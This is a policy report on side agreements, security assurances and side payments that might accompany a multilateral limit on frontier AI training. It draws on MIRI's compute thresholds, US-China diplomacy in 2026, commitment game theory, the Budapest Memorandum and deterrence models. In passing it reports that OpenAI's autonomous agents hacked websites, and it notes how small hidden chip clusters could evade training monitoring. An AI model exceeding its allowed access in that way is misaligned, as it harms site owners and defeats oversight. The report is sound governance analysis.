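# Bilateral security assurances alongside multilateral agreements on frontier AI training

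## Limits on frontier AI training and the promises states may want beside them

Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Researchers have drafted multilateral agreements to limit it, largely because they fear that someone will build a system nobody can control. No such agreement appears to be in force as of December 2026. In this report, a *training agreement* is any of these proposals or any treaty that may follow from them, and a *developer* is any organisation that trains frontier models.

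Governments that accept a limit on frontier AI training give up a possible source of wealth and military strength, and some would probably want something in return before they signed. A rival might promise not to exploit the pause, an ally might promise help after an attack, and a chip-producing state might promise a steady supply of chips. States can put such promises into separate, often bilateral, agreements alongside the multilateral one. Nobody has yet done this for frontier training, so the evidence on how it would go comes from draft agreements, formal models, existing AI arrangements that are narrower, and older treaties.

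### A training limit in numbers

One detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would keep AI below superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which they think could take decades.

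The draft's central rule sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

| Operations in the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval, and coalition authorities monitor the run |
| Below 10^22 | No approval and no monitoring |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word fragment) in the training text. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 9 × 10^23 operations, just under the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Neither model was at the frontier even in 2025, so the ceiling is well below what developers already do. The draft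 would stop new large training runs but let people keep using current AI systems.

A second rule bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If one H100 sustains 10^15 operations per second, about half its peak rate at eight-bit precision, sixteen would take about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. A small hidden cluster would therefore be much more useful for evading the monitoring than for breaking the ban.

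### Why chips, and what an operation count misses

Large-scale training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Most proposals therefore start from computing power, since physical chips are easier to track than algorithms, which can be sent by email. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues list supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections as ways to find chips. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one, which would allow more use with fewer visits.

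The operation count is still only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Better algorithms and data produce more capability from the same number of operations. *Effective compute* is *C* × *e*(*t*), where *C* is the operation count and *e*(*t*) is how much more efficient training has become since some starting date. The limit fixes only *C*. If efficiency doubled every year (an invented rate), a legal run of 10^24 operations two years from now would match a run of 4 × 10^24 today, the size of DeepSeek-R1. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. They would enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, but it is hard to believe that this could ever work as well as counting chips.

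No one knows at what count the danger begins. The draft acknowledges this and deliberately sets a low limit, because setting it too high could be catastrophic. But a low limit also catches more ordinary industry, and states that give up more can be expected to ask for more in return.

### Three states and what they fear

This section refers to three imagined states. The *leading state* has the best models. The *state close behind* has its own capable developers and hopes to catch up. The *dependent state* imports its chips, its models, or both. The United States and China roughly fit the first two descriptions today.

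A leading state that joins gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues concede that this would happen to the United States under their proposal, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. President Trump raised the first concern after a summit with President Xi Jinping in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he claimed a lead of at least a year. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Neither figure is a measurement, but the difference matters in negotiations because a government that believes in the longer lead will think it can ask for more in return for giving it up. Staying out is also dangerous, because the rival keeps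 training too, and if the fear of uncontrollable AI is correct, building it first gives no protection.

The state close behind fears being stuck in second place. Under a limit like MIRI's, the leading state would keep the models it has already trained and might go on training in secret. Outside an agreement, the state close behind is exposed to whatever the leading state does with its control over chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* reported that on 1 December China's commerce ministry said such rules aim to suppress Chinese AI and interfere in China's normal cooperation with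 other countries. The ministry is not neutral, but the worry is reasonable. If chip controls continued after China had joined a training agreement, China would have given up its chance to catch up and might have little in return.

The dependent state gives up the least training by joining, since it was never going to do any at the frontier, but it risks making its dependence permanent. It may never get an AI industry of its own, its larger chip clusters would sit in facilities that others inspect, and a supplier could still cut it off. Yet staying out would also bring penalties under the MIRI draft, which provides for export controls on chips and the inputs for making them, sanctions, visa bans, and, if all else fails, the disruption of dangerous projects. For those who join, Scher and colleagues mention benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". They expect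 that a coalition with both the United States and China in it would attract nearly all other states. No such coalition exists, and their forecast leaves open who would promise the security and in what form.

### The promises, and the terms for them

A *side agreement* accompanies the training agreement and binds only some of the states concerned, or a state and a developer. An example is a promise by the leading state to deliver chips to the dependent state for ten years if it joins the training agreement. The chips are a *side payment*, which is money, technology, access or a concession that one party gives another to get it to accept the training agreement.

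A *security assurance* is a promise about the recipient's security. A *negative* assurance is a promise not to harm the recipient. For example, the leading state might promise not to use its existing models to break into the electricity grid of the state close behind. A *positive* assurance is a promise to help. The leading state might promise to send engineers and share intelligence after an attack on the dependent state's networks. A *security guarantee* is a promise to defend the recipient. It is a stronger commitment than an assurance and usually has an alliance or military forces behind it. A familiar example is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all.

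A security assurance is a promise, but writers on AI agreements also use "assurance" to mean evidence, as when Scher and colleagues write that all parties will want "assurance that other parties are not engaged in secret AI capabilities projects". Gathering such evidence is usually called *verification*. An inspector can count the chips in a hall but can't determine whether a state will keep its promise to defend an ally in five years' time. The leading state might prove that it has trained nothing above 10^24 operations and still be planning to cut off the dependent state's chips. It might also sincerely promise protection while cheating on its training runs. A state may therefore need both verification and a promise of protection before it joins.

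In economics, *rent* is income above what is needed to keep someone in an activity. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. If its maker would still supply it at $15,000 (again an invented figure), the remaining $16,000 is rent, which the maker collects because chips are scarce. *Compliance cost* is what a party spends or forgoes because it keeps the agreement. For a university with 64 H100s, it would include the expense of moving them into a monitored facility and the value of any research dropped because of the rules.

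The last pair is *principal and agent*. A principal relies on an agent to act for it, and the agent has its own interests and often knows more. For example, when a government lets a developer report its own operation counts, the government is the principal and the developer is the agent. The developer knows the true count and would sometimes gain by reporting a lower one.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

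The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to limit training.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a round of economic and trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington within days, and the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"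 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel has a plausible use. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders from anyone. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A direct line would at least give them a way to begin. Such an incident is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

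On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The new American rules on remote chip access added some friction when they came out six days later. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that would mean, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

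The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. One could see it as loosely similar to a negative security assurance, since each side accepts some restraint in how it might fight the other. But it is an oral understanding that the public knows from one side's account, and it does not limit how large a model anyone may train.

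The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was also separate from the November round of the dialogue, which the two governments had confirmed for the 27th, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It remains unconfirmed whether that round took place or what it produced. According to 聯合新聞網, the Chinese commerce ministry complained about American computing rules in a statement on 1 December and did not mention the dialogue, but this omission is weak evidence of whether the round took place.

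As both governments describe them, the dialogue and the incident channel do not limit training, because they include no ceiling on operations, no rule about where chips may be located and no inspections. They could one day accompany a training agreement, and a working channel might make one easier to run, but the two countries could keep both going for years while their developers trained ever larger models. Trump said in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and VOA reports that he has also declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives Trump more room to approve discussions. Trump gave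 the same confidence as his reason not to open up American AI to China. Reuters expected the two presidents to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

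## When a security assurance is believable

Neither president gave up anything to reach the understanding on human control of weapons that Bessent described after Shenzhen, and neither would lose much by dropping it. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk*. They are some evidence of intent, since a government that keeps repeating a goal may hold it, but a government with the opposite plan could use the same words. In game theory, a *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still serve the promiser's interests when the time comes.

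*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to AI in detail. It asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The concern is a *decisive strategic advantage*, an advantage across every kind of power that would let a state get its way indefinitely. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may well be impossible, but a rival that believed in it might attack first. Their paper consists of formal models and arguments from international relations research. It deals with promises that the United States makes on its own and leaves agreements between states to future work, so applying it to side agreements takes some extrapolation.

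### Ways to back a promise

Suppose the leading state promises the state close behind that it will never use its AI models to attack the other's electricity grid. It could *tie its hands*, which means ensuring that it will suffer if it breaks the promise. The usual method is to promise in public, so that voters and foreign governments can punish a breach. To use invented figures, if the penalty is 10 and attacking the grid would gain the leading state 4, it would end up 6 worse off, so it keeps its promise. If the attack would gain it 40, it would end up 30 better off, so the penalty would not deter it. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if *V* ≤ *m*, where *V* is its gain from exploiting its advantage and *m* is the penalty.

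Some evidence suggests that a state's reputation affects whether its assurances are believed. Patell and Guest cite Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) for the claim that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. Coercion depends on assurances too, because the target has little reason to give in if it expects punishment anyway. Patell and Guest also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that the fear of losing one's reputation can make assurances credible. But survey respondents react to a hypothetical scenario, which cannot reproduce the temptation of a decisive advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments can punish a breach only if they still have some power over the state that committed it.

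*Sunk costs* are costs that a state pays now, whatever it does later. Suppose the leading state spends 10 on a joint crisis centre. The money is gone whether or not the state later attacks, so if attacking was worth 40 more than restraint before, it still is. The spending also doesn't reveal good intentions, because an aggressive government would make any payment that a restrained one would. Suppose a war today would leave the leading state 30 worse off. A restrained government, which has no wish to attack later, would pay up to 30 to avoid that war. An aggressive government would pay up to 70, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 40 by attacking later.

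*Installment costs* fall due in the future, again regardless of what the state does, and they fail for the same reason. The leading state might pay the crisis centre's running costs every year for a decade and still attack in the tenth year.

*Reducible costs* are more promising. The state pays up front and gets some or all of the money back by keeping its promise. For example, it might deposit assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacks. This doesn't depend on angry voters, but the deposit must still be at least as large as the gain from attacking. Patell and Guest also note that if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until the day after to attack. They suggest that the state deposit chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The deposit could then stay in place indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy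 the chips after a breach. A training agreement that already moved chips into monitored facilities might make this easier, though only if some of the facilities were abroad. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. A state strong enough to overpower its rival might also be strong enough to take its chips back.

The last approach is to remove the option to attack, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. The leading state could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or that refuse to help with an attack even when their operators ask. If this worked and the rival could confirm it, the rival would no longer need to fear an attack. However, developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also need evidence that no secret models exist, that nobody has retrained the known ones, and that those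 models won't help to build a successor without the restriction. Even a research model that seems harmless might invent something with military uses.

Some weapons could have restrictions built in, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace. Assets could also degrade automatically after an attack. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a roughly similar automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty can therefore start without fresh agreement among the great powers, but some countries may refuse to apply it.

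A government that wanted to start now would have weaker tools. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. They think several such measures together might be enough even if any one alone would fail. But the details could easily go wrong. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never became law, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within an hour, in which case it would fall outside that definition.

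### Stronger states and new governments

The example with a penalty of 10 illustrates the *power shift problem*, the first of the two main difficulties that Patell and Guest identify. The attack might be worth 4 today and 40 in five years, once the leading state's AI is much more capable. The same growth could shrink the penalty, since losing a deposit that looks enormous now would matter little to a much richer state. A promise that is sincere and well backed in 2027 could therefore be worth breaking in 2032.

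A training agreement would reduce this problem while it worked, because it would stop the leading state from training far stronger models. Security assurances would then matter most for what the training limit doesn't cover, such as the leading state's existing models and its control over chips. The state close behind would also want to know what happens if the agreement ends, because a promise that lapsed with the training limit would lapse just when that state needed it.

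The second difficulty, called the *type shift problem*, is that intentions change. An election can replace the decision-makers, and people who have never held overwhelming power may discover that they like it. A new president will take office in the United States in January 2029 and may see little reason to honour a predecessor's oral understanding. Regular diplomacy helps a bit because it gives the rival fresh evidence about the people currently in charge, but not about who will be in charge later.

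The two difficulties are more dangerous together, when the penalty has become too small to deter an attack and a new government notices. A change of government would do no harm if the penalty exceeded the gain for even the most aggressive government that could come to power, and the size of the penalty would hardly matter if the current government would never attack.

### Partial trust

A frightened rival does not need an assurance that meets so high a standard. The state close behind has to choose between fighting now and risking an attack later. Patell and Guest show that it prefers to fight only if *p* > *c*/*V*, where *p* is the chance that the other side will attack later, *c* is what the rival would lose by fighting now, and *V* is what the rival would lose in the later attack.

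Suppose the rival would lose 100 if attacked later and 30 by fighting now. It fights if it puts the chance of a later attack above 30%. At an estimate of 40%, waiting has an expected loss of 40, so the rival fights. If an assurance lowers the estimate to 25%, the expected loss falls to 25 and the rival waits.

The rival need not trust the leading state much for its estimate of the chance of a devastating attack to fall from 40% to 25%. Suppose the 40% came from two judgments, a 50% chance that the leading state would ever gain an overwhelming advantage and an 80% chance that it would then use it. An assurance that reduced the 80% to 50% would bring the total down to 25%. The rival would think the leading state as likely as not to break its promise when it could, and would still decide against war. Verification can also lower the total, by making an overwhelming advantage less likely. If inspections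 under a training agreement cut the chance of such an advantage from 50% to 20%, the total would be 16% even without an assurance. Better verification can therefore make up for a weaker promise, and vice versa.

The result depends heavily on what the rival thinks it could lose. If the feared loss is 300, the threshold falls to 10% and the same assurance fails. This is one reason disagreements about the military value of AI matter so much. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI won't let any state safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have less to fear and a modest promise might satisfy them. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that beliefs matter here even when they're wrong.

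No one can measure these probabilities, and leaders don't make decisions this way. The formula also describes a decision to start a war. A government deciding whether to join a training agreement has less drastic ways to refuse, and could demand a much better promise before joining.

### What Ukraine was promised

The best-known test of written security assurances involves the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. About 1,900 strategic warheads remained there, although Moscow kept operational control of them. Ukraine gave them up through two documents. The Trilateral Statement, which the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed in January 1994, dealt largely with the exchange of weapons for compensation. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances as it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation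 Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons.

The compensation was specific. Within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukrainian power stations, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to help pay for this and deduct the sum from its later purchases of Russian uranium. It also confirmed at least $175 million in disarmament aid for Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

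The promises in Budapest did much worse.

| Promise to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum | What happened |
|---|---|
| Respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
| Refrain from the threat or use of force, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter | Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine in 2014, then launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022 |
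| Refrain from economic coercion to gain advantages over it | Russia held up Ukrainian exports in August 2013, while Ukraine was preparing a trade agreement with the European Union |
| Seek immediate Security Council action to help it if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, in which nuclear weapons are used | Russia made nuclear threats after 2022, and it holds a veto in the Council |
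| Not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacks them or their allies in alliance with a nuclear state | Russia has not used them |
| Consult if questions arise about these promises | Russia's foreign minister stayed away from talks with the other signatories in March 2014, and Ukraine asked for consultations again just before the 2022 invasion |

The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine. Their positive assurance covered only nuclear aggression and committed them only to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. They imposed sanctions after 2014 and sent large quantities of weapons after 2022, though the memorandum required neither. Russia, the neighbour most likely to attack, broke its negative assurance. Ukraine never had an alliance guarantee, so it is misleading to cite its case as proof that such guarantees are worthless.

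Both difficulties that Patell and Guest describe arose with the Budapest Memorandum. Boris Yeltsin signed it for Russia in 1994, but Vladimir Putin was in power in 2014. By then Russia's army had recovered, Ukraine's had decayed, and Ukraine had long since given up its warheads. The memorandum had no penalty clause, so any penalty depended on what other governments decided afterwards, and Putin evidently judged that the gains would outweigh it. He also argued in March 2014 that Ukraine's revolution might have created a new state, to which Russia had no obligations. This was a poor excuse, but governments that want to escape a commitment can usually find one.

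By contrast, the exchange of warheads for fuel needed little long-term trust, because each side could watch the other's deliveries and stop its own. A side agreement on AI could deliver chips or money in the same way, continuing for as long as inspectors find no breach. A promise of non-aggression is much harder to divide into instalments.

Nobody knows, though, whether Ukraine would have prevented the invasion by keeping the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. It would have needed time and money to gain full control of them and maintain them, and would have faced heavy pressure from Russia and the West. Kazakhstan received similar assurances when it gave up its Soviet warheads, and Russia hasn't invaded it. Still, a government considering a training agreement will remember Ukraine better than Kazakhstan.

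### Assurances to everyone and guarantees to allies

In April 1995, a month before the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, the Security Council adopted Resolution 984, which took note of statements by the five recognised nuclear powers that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT. China's promise had no conditions, while the other four made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power. The resolution recognised that victims of nuclear aggression would want the Council to act immediately, but it created no forces to help them and set no penalty for a nuclear power that broke its promise.

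No nuclear power has broken these negative assurances by using nuclear weapons. This is limited evidence that the assurances work, because states have had many other reasons to avoid nuclear use since 1945. In terms of the earlier example, a breach may usually have been worth 4, and we don't know whether the promises would hold if it were worth 40.

Breaking a guarantee to an ally would do a state far more damage than breaking a statement to the Security Council, even though the guarantee can look weak on paper. NATO's Article 5 leaves each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force. But NATO members also plan together, station troops on each other's territory, and know that abandoning one ally would frighten the rest.

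Much of an alliance's deterrent effect seems to come from the public promise itself. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) used a dataset of nuclear weapons stationed abroad between 1950 and 2000 to compare tied hands (a penalty for breaking a promise) with sunk costs (money already spent to back it). Formal alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks. Their summary for LSE (2014) reports that these alliances did so far better than ordinary ones, and that public commitments were even more effective than placing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil. This fits the argument that tied hands make a promise more believable than sunk costs do. But the study covers promises to defend an ally, whereas the leading state in the example promises not to attack a rival. Nuclear states may also choose allies for reasons that affect the chance of an attack, which makes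 the effect of the promise itself hard to isolate.

A related question is whether a protected state gives up weapons of its own. This is closer to what a training agreement requires, particularly of a state that depends on a more powerful ally. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) combines a statistical analysis of many cases with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concludes that guarantees significantly reduce the recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons. However, patrons don't give guarantees at random. They may choose threatened states, which have more reason to want nuclear weapons, or obedient ones, which would not have sought them anyway.

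The United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea in 1971, and the South Korean government began work towards a nuclear weapon soon afterwards. Strong American pressure later led it to give up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The alliance protected South Korea but also gave the United States something to threaten it with, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from feeling safe. Baillie (2018) argues that allies judge a guarantee by American capability, interests and resolve. The 1971 withdrawal raised doubts mainly about resolve.

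*Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter 2014) explains why some states might refuse protection. A guarantee reduces a state's fear of *abandonment*, or having to fight alone, which is one motive for getting nuclear weapons. But it can increase the fear of *entrapment*, in which the ally drags the protected state into a war it would rather avoid. Reiter compares several kinds of commitment, including alliances and nuclear weapons stationed abroad, because the balance between the two fears may differ between them. A threatened state may refuse to host such weapons, for example. The AI equivalent might be a dependent state that becomes a target by hosting its protector's data centres. Offering more protection could then make the side agreement less attractive.

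*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) sets a high standard for security guarantees. It finds that only two kinds of states decide the bomb is essential to their security, very powerful ones and weak ones without "ironclad security guarantees". In its theory, a state must be willing to build the bomb, which requires a grave threat that no reliable ally covers, and must have the opportunity, which requires enough relative power. A guarantee could therefore appear to have worked when the recipient never had the opportunity to build the bomb. The same caution would apply to a dependent state that joined a training agreement but could never have trained a frontier model.

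Guarantees also need maintenance. Dalton (2026) writes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are under American nuclear protection, and that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea are among those with at least some public debate about doing so. These countries haven't built nuclear weapons, so the guarantees haven't failed yet. But surveys in South Korea have found strong support for nuclear weapons even among people who trust the American guarantee, which suggests that fear of abandonment only partly explains that support.

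The nuclear studies mostly support the idea that a state may do without a dangerous technology if a strong ally protects it. This gives some reason to think that the leading state in AI could persuade a friendly state that depends on it to do without frontier training. The studies are much less useful for the United States and China, because neither will rely on the other for its defence.

### Sabotage as the alternative

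Some researchers think promises between such rivals have no realistic chance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks likely to succeed, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it could be stable if states managed it carefully.

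*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explicitly rejects assurances, though not agreements as such. It argues that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" and that Russia would take no comfort from American promises of peaceful use. It also argues that states won't rush into inspections without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage supplies, and that a wary state wouldn't accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. This last point seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace verification with declarations of peaceful intent.

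Their case against assurances, though, treats trust as something a state either has or lacks. Patell and Guest reply, as in the worked example, that a rival may need only enough reassurance to stay below the point at which it would fight. They concede that their measures would probably be insufficient against a rival that was sure the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, but they think real governments will be much less certain. So a lot depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Kreps and colleagues include Mueller's warning that those leaders might have no interest in preventive attacks and might prefer to let American developers find the way and then follow quickly.

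Sabotage also has credibility problems. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that each side would grow more paranoid about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered some of these objections. They argue that big data centres are hard to hide, that security at most AI developers is lax, and that a state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. They also think a threat can work without a precise red line, as the threat of retaliation for a major cyberattack seems to. An attacker may not need to hit every target, but sabotage can only be a lasting restraint if it holds back a determined great power for years,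 which is much harder than damaging one training run.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks there is too little trust for these promises to solve the problem alone, so he treats them as a baseline for further measures. He also wants both countries to make their societies and AI systems harder to cripple. Each would then expect to lose less from a later attack, and would tolerate a higher risk of one before fighting. In the worked example, if the feared loss fell from 100 to 60, the rival would tolerate a risk of up to 50%. Mazarr's optimism rests on his view that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, and a sudden leap would undermine much of it.

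The power shift problem also weakens deterrence. A threat of sabotage can add to the penalty for breaking a promise, but only while the threatened state is vulnerable. If that state pulls far enough ahead, it can protect its data centres and ignore the threat, just as it could ignore a damaged reputation.

Deterrence also requires assurances. Patell and Guest, following the economist Thomas Schelling, note that a deterrent threat works only if the other side also believes that complying will spare it from punishment. Suppose the state close behind the leader warns that it will sabotage any training run above the agreed limit. The leading state has a reason to stay below the limit only if it believes that its rival will then leave its data centres alone.

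## What it takes for a state to join, and how side payments divide the gains

Even a state that believed all its rivals' promises would stay out of a training agreement if it expected to do better outside. Economists call this the *participation constraint*. A state joins only if

*A* + *T* ≥ *O*,

where *A* is what the agreement is worth to that state, *T* is the side payment it receives (a negative number if it pays one), and *O* is what it can expect if it refuses. Negotiators can work on all three. A believable security assurance raises *A*, a delivery of chips raises *T*, and the export controls and sanctions in the MIRI draft lower *O*.

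The consequences of refusing to join depend heavily on a state's size. If the United States or China refused, there would probably be no agreement, so each has to compare the agreement with an AI race. If a smaller state refused, the others would probably go ahead without it.

### Two states in a race

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, give a simple way to calculate *O* for two rivals. The agreement is worth 1 to each of them. Winning the race is worth *W*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and *p* is a state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as 0 and so does catastrophe. Racing is then worth

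*O* = *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*.

Aarne and Petrie use the formula mainly to ask whether a state that has already joined would cheat. Here *p* is the first cheater's chance of winning, and quick detection keeps it near 50% because the other side starts racing too. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when *p* is above 74%. They treat the decision to join as the same game with unequal starting positions, and conclude that even a state with an 80% chance of winning may gain by joining, given plausible values.

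That can happen, but not at the values in their example, where racing would be worth 1.08 to such a state. The chance of catastrophe would have to reach about 17% for it to join without payment. They also make a slip in one formula, stating that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if *d* exceeds 1/*W*. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/*W*, which is 33% rather than 67% when *W* is 1.5.

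The inputs are guesses. Aarne and Petrie start their 10% estimate from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They adjust upwards because a race would be more dangerous than the average future. Their *W* of 1.5 is a compromise between the values different states might place on winning. A state that valued each extra piece of territory as much as the last might put it between 2 and 10, and one that mostly wanted to keep what it has might put it near 1.

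### A payment that both can accept

Suppose winning is worth 2, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the leader would win 80% of the races that don't end in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 to the leader and 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 to the laggard. The laggard would therefore gain 0.68 from an agreement worth 1 to each, but the leader would lose 0.28 and so refuse it.

The laggard can pay the leader to join. The leader needs at least 0.28, and the laggard would pay up to 0.68 rather than race. If they agreed on the midpoint, 0.48, the leader would end up with 1.48 and the laggard with 0.52, each 0.20 more than in a race.

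It can make sense for the weaker state to compensate the stronger one, because the leader gives up far more by stopping. Aarne and Petrie mention concessions from the laggard as a way to win over a reluctant leader. China, for example, might offer access to its market or a guaranteed supply of rare earths. China would be wise to grant these in stages, as Russia and Ukraine did when they exchanged fuel for warheads.

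The range of acceptable payments depends on how dangerous both sides think the race is.

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing is worth to the leader | Racing is worth to the laggard | Payments from laggard to leader that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 only |
| 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.68 |
| 37.5% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.80 |

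At 37.5% the leader would join without a side payment, and at 50% it would pay the laggard up to 0.20. The width of the range of acceptable payments is 2 − *W*(1 − *d*), which is the agreement's total value to the two states minus the race's total value. The leader's odds of winning don't appear in this expression, so a bigger lead raises the payment the leader requires but doesn't make a deal harder to find, as long as both states agree about the lead.

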